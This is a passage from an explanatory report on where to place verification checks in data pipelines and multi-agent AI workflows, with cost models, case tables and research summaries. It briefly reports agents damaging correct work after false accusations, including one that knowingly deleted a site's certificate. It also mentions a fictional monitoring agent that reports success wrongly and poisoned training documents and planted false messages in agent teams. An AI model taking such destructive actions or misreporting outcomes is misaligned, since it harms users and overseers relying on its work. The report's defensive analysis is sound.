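| At every clinic, before ordering | 4% | 80% | $900 per clinic | $2,880 | $1,010 | $1,870 |
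| At every clinic, after delivery | 4% | 90% | $200 per clinic | $720 | $1,010 | −$290 |

The check before fan-out is the best overall. It catches a smaller share of errors than the check on the model's reading, but it also covers the conversion program. If it caught less than 60% of errors, the check on the model's reading would be better. The check before ordering prevents the most harm because it also covers the clinics' own programs, but the clinics have to pay for it 100 times.

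A second check is worth less than the first. With the catalogue check in place, adding a check at every clinic before ordering is worth about $140 a week if it catches 80% of the errors the catalogue check missed. If it catches none of them, it loses about $290 a week. But if a wrong order cost ten times as much, the clinics' check would be worth more than $6,000 a week even if it caught none of those errors.

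The table also undervalues the check after delivery because it includes only one week of harm. Suppose a fault in the conversion program would spoil the catalogue for ten weeks. Finding it after the first delivery would prevent nine more weeks of wrong orders, worth $900,000.

A real operator would have to measure these rates. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) suggests counting how often the workers and the checker are wrong on a sample of cases with trusted answers.

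### Errors that arise after a check

Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, use a similar formula to study long chains. In their model, a check before each step may catch an error from earlier steps, but the step can then add a new one. If each step spoils correct work 10% of the time, the share of wrong outputs is:

| Steps | No checks | Each check catches 20% | Each check catches 60% |
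|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 29% | 16% |
| 25 | 93% | 36% | 16% |
| 100 | practically 100% | 36% | 16% |

Even a weak check stops errors from accumulating without limit if it runs at every step. A single perfect check at the start would hardly help a chain of 25 steps, since nearly all the errors arise later. Perfect checks before every step would still leave 10% of outputs wrong, because only a check on the finished output could catch the last step's mistakes.

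These results come from theory, not from measurements of working agents. In the model, work is either right or wrong, and checks never introduce errors.

### When a staged release helps

If the wholesaler sends the catalogue to one clinic first, the benefit depends on whether a failure there attracts attention. Let s be the share of consumers in the first stage and q the chance that someone notices the failure before the release continues. If the error affects every consumer, the staged release avoids a share of the harm equal to

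q × (1 − s).

Suppose a malformed catalogue crashes the ordering program, and there is a 95% chance that someone notices in time. With s = 1%, the staged release avoids 94% of the harm. If the catalogue instead has a wrong pack size, the clinic's program places an order as usual. If the chance of noticing is then only 5%, the staged release avoids about 5% of the harm, and the other 99 clinics almost always receive the error too.

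Waiting longer helps only if it makes someone more likely to notice the error. A program that compared the first clinic's order with its usual order could flag this failure, which otherwise triggers no alert.

A small first stage can also miss an obvious failure. If a file crashes one computer in 1,000, a first stage of 100 computers has only a 9.5% chance of including one that crashes, while a stage of 3,000 has a 95% chance.

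### The argument for checking at the end

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes a program that copies a file from one computer to another. A disk can return damaged data, a program can copy it wrongly, the network can lose part of it, and either computer can crash. Making the network perfectly reliable would remove only the network's errors.

The copying program therefore needs a check that covers the whole route. Computer B reads the finished copy back from its disk and calculates a checksum, a short number that depends on the file's contents. Computer A compares this with the checksum of the original, and if the two differ, the program copies the file again.

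According to the end-to-end argument, only the programs at the two ends know enough to guarantee that the job is complete and correct, so checks along the way cannot replace the final check. Earlier checks are worth having only if they save time or money.

Replacing lost data along the way can greatly reduce how much has to be resent. Suppose the network loses one packet (a small piece of a file) in every 100, and the program resends the whole file whenever a packet is missing. A file of 100 packets needs about 2.7 attempts on average, but a file of 1,000 packets needs about 23,000. If the network replaces each lost packet as it goes, it sends about 1,010 packets in total for the larger file. The final check is still necessary, but it rarely finds anything wrong.

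At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a network checked every packet on its way from one gateway computer to the next. The checks did not cover data while a gateway was storing it, but programmers assumed their files were safe. One gateway swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes, which damaged parts of an operating system's source code. The owners had to compare their files by hand with old printed listings.

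A final check of this kind needs the original for comparison and a way to start again. Neither the reviewer in the financial chain nor Singh and Pawar's end check had both, so their poor results aren't evidence against the end-to-end argument.

The argument also depends on what is at the end of the chain. In a telephone call, a listener who misses a word can ask the speaker to repeat it, so a slightly damaged packet is better than a delay. Someone who plays a recorded message later can't ask, so Saltzer and colleagues favour more accuracy earlier on. The clinics' orders are like the recorded message because the clinics can't return the gloves, so the last really useful check comes before the order.

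Trust also affects where a check belongs. Moors's *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"* treats it as a criterion for deciding whether to place a function at the ends of a system or closer to the middle. A clinic that doesn't trust the wholesaler's check has a reason to run its own, even if the wholesaler could check more cheaply.

### Inspections on a production line

A factory that ruins a part loses the material and all the work that went into it, whereas a computer can resend a lost packet with little effort. Early checks are therefore more attractive in factories than in computer networks. In *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, Lindsay and Bishop (1964) looked for the locations and amounts of inspection that would minimize the total cost of inspections and scrap.

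They found that the cheapest plan lies at an extreme point, where the amounts of inspection are at their allowed limits. In a simple case, this means inspecting either every part at a given stage or none. If each inspection costs $1 and prevents $3 of harm on average, the factory should inspect every part, because the hundredth inspection is worth as much as the first. If each prevents only 50 cents of harm, it should inspect none.

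A staged release is a justified exception to this rule because copies of one file share their defects, so testing a few can reveal a fault in all of them. Inspecting one of several separate parts reveals little about the next, since each can have its own defects.

Later work turned the theory into rules of thumb. Tang and Tang (1996), in *When to Inspect!*, list five places for an inspection, and each has a counterpart among automated systems:

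- After a step that often produces defects, such as a model reading a bad scan.
- Before an expensive step, such as a laboratory study of a protein that may have the wrong label.
- Before a step where a defect could jam a machine, as the feature file did to Cloudflare's proxy.
- Before a step that covers up defects, such as turning figures into prose.
- Before a step that makes repairs costly, such as training a model on the data.

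The National Academies, in guidance on construction, similarly count work as critical to quality if one generic defect would require many repairs or if nobody will be able to reach the work later. These criteria correspond to fan-out and irreversibility in this report.

Many chains need both early and late checks. An early check is most useful when later steps multiply an error, hide it or make it hard to undo. If errors can enter at many points, the final consumer has the best information, and starting again is easy, a late check is most useful.

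### Which steps in an agent workflow matter most

*Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) planted faults in individual steps of more than 100 AI workflows for reasoning, mathematics and programming, and recorded over 15,000 runs. Faults in the last step did the most damage to the final answer, followed by faults in the first. Faults in the middle steps did the least, because later steps could often correct them.

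Singh and Pawar advise starting with the first handoff, but every planted error in the chain they studied entered there, so their advice doesn't contradict this result. Ro and colleagues measured the damage a fault does once it occurs, which corresponds to H. An operator would also need to know how often each step goes wrong.

Ro and colleagues found almost no link between a step's fan-out and the damage from its faults. This is consistent with the catalogue example because they judged each workflow by a single final answer. A faulty step that fed five others could still spoil only one result, whereas an error in the catalogue harms 100 separate clinics.

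Checking can also be slow and expensive. In the most extreme cases, adding one kind of verifier to a single output multiplied the time by 28.9 or the cost by 53.2. To reduce the delay, *Sherlock* lets the next step start while the verifier is still working, then rolls that step back if the verifier changes the output. This works well for a draft, but an agent can't simply undo a payment it has already sent.

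### Why a puzzle could afford a check at every step

Meyerson and colleagues went much further and used a vote to decide every move in their Towers of Hanoi puzzle. They ran GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that got about one move in 1,000 wrong.

The number of votes needed grows very slowly with the length of the task. To complete s steps with probability t, the winning answer needs a lead of at least

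k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p),

rounded up, where p is the chance that a single answer is right. With p = 0.999 and t = 95%, a million steps need a lead of three votes, and a billion steps need only four. The total cost still rises with the number of steps, since the system has to vote on each one.

Voting would not have worked on larger pieces of work, because if each answer covered 10,000 moves, only about one in 22,000 would be entirely correct. Keeping each job small also meant that each call needed and received only the current position, the previous move and the winning strategy.

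The value formula helps explain why this worked so well. H was large at every step because one wrong move could ruin the solution, while an extra vote required one call to a cheap model. Nothing irreversible happened while the system collected votes. The errors also seemed fairly independent, since no step went wrong in both of two runs on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps.

Voting also suits a puzzle with a known procedure because a program can simply count matching answers. Two good summaries of a company filing may differ in every sentence, so a program would first have to judge whether they mean the same thing. The puzzle also starts from a correct position, which matters because voting would not catch a misreading repeated in every vote, such as a smudged 40 read as 400.

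Meyerson and colleagues accept that some important tasks may not divide into such small steps, or that the right division may be too hard to find. One step in their run needed 18 rounds of votes. In a long task, a single step on which the model is usually wrong can spoil the result.

### The earlier cases side by side

The last column below is a judgment about where a check would have helped most, because nobody has rerun most of these cases with a better check.

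| Case and seed error | Route | Loud or silent | Fan-out | Could it be undone? | Check that failed or was missing | Best place for a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike: 21 fields, 20 values | Rule file to sensors | Loud | About 8.5 million computers | Yes, but often one machine at a time | Validator relied on the wrong definition | On a test computer, before release |
| Cloudflare, November 2025: duplicate features | Query to file to proxies | Loud in the new proxy, silent in the old | The whole network | Yes, by restoring one file | Size limit found the fault, but the program then crashed | Before distribution, against the previous file |
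| Invented package name | Skill file to copied projects | Silent | 237 projects | Yes, through the registry | Nobody looked up the name | When the model writes the name |
| Wrong protein labels | One database entry to the next | Silent | Many entries and databases | Rarely in practice | Software trusted labels that were themselves copies | Before copying, against laboratory evidence |
| False financial figure | Four agents in a line | Silent | One report | Yes, before publication | Reviewer had no filing | At the first handoff, against the filing |
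| False notice in an agent team | Hub to workers | Silent | Up to the whole team | Yes, in the test | Reviewers in the team | On the hub's outgoing messages |
| Failed agent runs | Early belief to later actions | Mostly silent | About five later uses | Often, with a new plan | Agents left the evidence unused | Before acting on the plan, against the original task |
| Bad training documents | Data to weights to products | Silent | Every model built on the base | Often only by retraining | Filters and general ability tests | Before training, and before an agent's risky commands |
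| Loss of rare cases | Model output to the next model | Silent | Later generations | Yes, if the original data survives | Filters judged examples one at a time | Before each new generation, against the original data |
| Old United article | Website to search engine to Bloomberg | Silent, then loud | Traders everywhere | The price recovered, but the trades stood | Software and a reporter took the article for new | Before the summary goes to Bloomberg |

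Most of these chains already had a check. These checks often failed because they used the same information as the steps they were checking, or because they could not correct or stop the errors they found. Moving them to a better point in the chain would not have fixed either problem.

### How a check can do harm

A check can also fail and cause harm. CrowdStrike's sensor and Cloudflare's bot detector were both checks, and each brought down systems it was meant to protect.

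A check can also spoil correct work. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) distinguishes the rate at which a revision step corrects wrong answers from the rate at which it corrupts right ones. Suppose 3% of outputs are wrong, and a reviewer fixes 80% of those but spoils 3% of the correct ones. The reviewer fixes 2.4% of all outputs and spoils 2.9%, so the work would be better without the review. Leaving correct work alone matters more when errors are rarer.

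AI agents can be especially bad at handling false alarms. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 365 tasks in which someone falsely blamed an agent's correct work for a later problem. The agent had evidence that its work was correct but could not check the accusation. The worst model damaged the work in 60% of runs. One agent recognised that deleting a website's certificate would disable the site's secure connections, then deleted the certificate anyway.

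A false alarm from a checkpoint could do similar damage if it goes directly to an agent that can make changes. A safer checkpoint would hold the work and request evidence. Mao and colleagues reduced harm by 74% with a gate that could intervene before such changes, but the gate relied on signals provided by their test.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) points out that if a system has a fixed budget, a verifier and its retries use computation that the working agent could have spent on a better answer. In a theoretical model from Itkin's *How Much Does Correctness Cost?* (2026), each added corrector helps less than the last, and biased correctors make the result worse if they pull the other agents towards them too strongly.

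A cheap check may also depend on the same tool as the work it checks. In one of Anand and Singh's examples, a cheap test is the best choice if the chance that its tool is faulty is below about 35%. Above that, a more expensive independent check is worth the money.

Finally, people may relax because a check exists, as the programmers at MIT did. Asking a person to approve everything doesn't solve this. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that too many requests lead people to click "approve" without thinking, while too few allow irreversible damage. A team can test whether a check still works by planting a few harmless errors and counting how many it catches.

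### Who has a reason to pay

In the catalogue example, the best check costs the wholesaler $20 a week and saves the clinics $2,400. If the wholesaler bears less than about 0.8% of the clinics' losses, through refunds or lost customers, it has no financial reason to run the check.

Each clinic has a reason to run its own check before ordering, because the check costs about $10 and saves about $29. If all 100 clinics did this, they would spend $1,010 a week in total, but a single $20 check at the wholesaler would have a higher net value.

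The clinics could pay the wholesaler 20 cents each. But a clinic that refused would still receive the corrected catalogue, so each has a reason to let the others pay. The wholesaler also can't charge undeclared consumers, since it doesn't know they exist. A contract that made the wholesaler cover 5% of the clinics' losses would be simpler. The check would then save the wholesaler $120 a week, six times its cost.

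In some of the real cases, too, the people who find or fix an error aren't the ones who benefit. When a scientist corrects an old GenBank entry, the benefit goes to strangers who might otherwise have copied the wrong label. Customers who delay a software update can avoid faults that show up for those who install it first.

Paying for checks centrally can also be unfair to those who don't need them. Saltzer and colleagues note that when a shared network provides extra reliability, programs that don't need it still bear the added expense or delay. The wholesaler could offer an unchecked catalogue immediately and a checked one an hour later, but it would have to maintain both.

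### What guidance for agent systems recommends

*Cascading Failures*, a training lesson from the security software company Snyk, describes a fictional accident in which every agent does its own job correctly. A faulty data source makes busy servers look almost idle. A planning agent proposes removing capacity, and a rule automatically approves the change because someone has classified such savings as low-risk. The servers then drop so many requests that a monitoring agent sees fewer alerts and reports success.

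Snyk recommends an independent check between the agent that makes a plan and the one that carries it out. Whether a change needs human approval should depend on how much of the system it could affect, regardless of its label. The approver should see a way to undo the change and the assumption behind it. An assumption such as "servers are only 3% busy" would probably prompt questions that a list of technical settings would not.

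The lesson also recommends that operators watch for signals that have disappeared, such as health checks that no longer run. Agents should record where each memory came from, so that people can remove false conclusions after an accident. Otherwise, an agent might read its own record of a "successful" saving and propose the same change again.

Snyk admits that reviewers' fatigue and the cost of reviews push organisations towards approving more changes automatically. Organisations rarely have a measurement that discourages this until something goes badly wrong. The payment problem also arises within a single company, because the team that saves time on reviews may not be the one that has to repair the damage.

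Researchers who work on agents' tools focus more on irreversible actions. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that a better model can't remove the harm from an action that has already happened and can't be cleanly reversed. It recommends delaying such actions or redesigning the tools so that people can undo the actions. For example, a clinic could hold its orders for an hour before sending them to the wholesaler.

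*POLAR* (2026) describes a gate that checks whether an action can be undone before an agent takes it. People list in advance which actions reverse which others, and the gate blocks any action that has no acceptable reversal. The gate improved the average results of four of the six agents tested on airline tasks. However, the list has to be correct, and each new set of tools needs its own list.

The report by Reid and colleagues, written with support from the Australian government, recommends testing agents in stages that gradually increase the possible harm. It leaves the choice of safeguards to each organisation because the severity of a failure depends on where the agents work. In 2025 Reid and colleagues found no established standards for governing such systems. An organisation that follows their advice still has to estimate the harm to its own customers, and the method doesn't require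 it to count harm to anyone further downstream.
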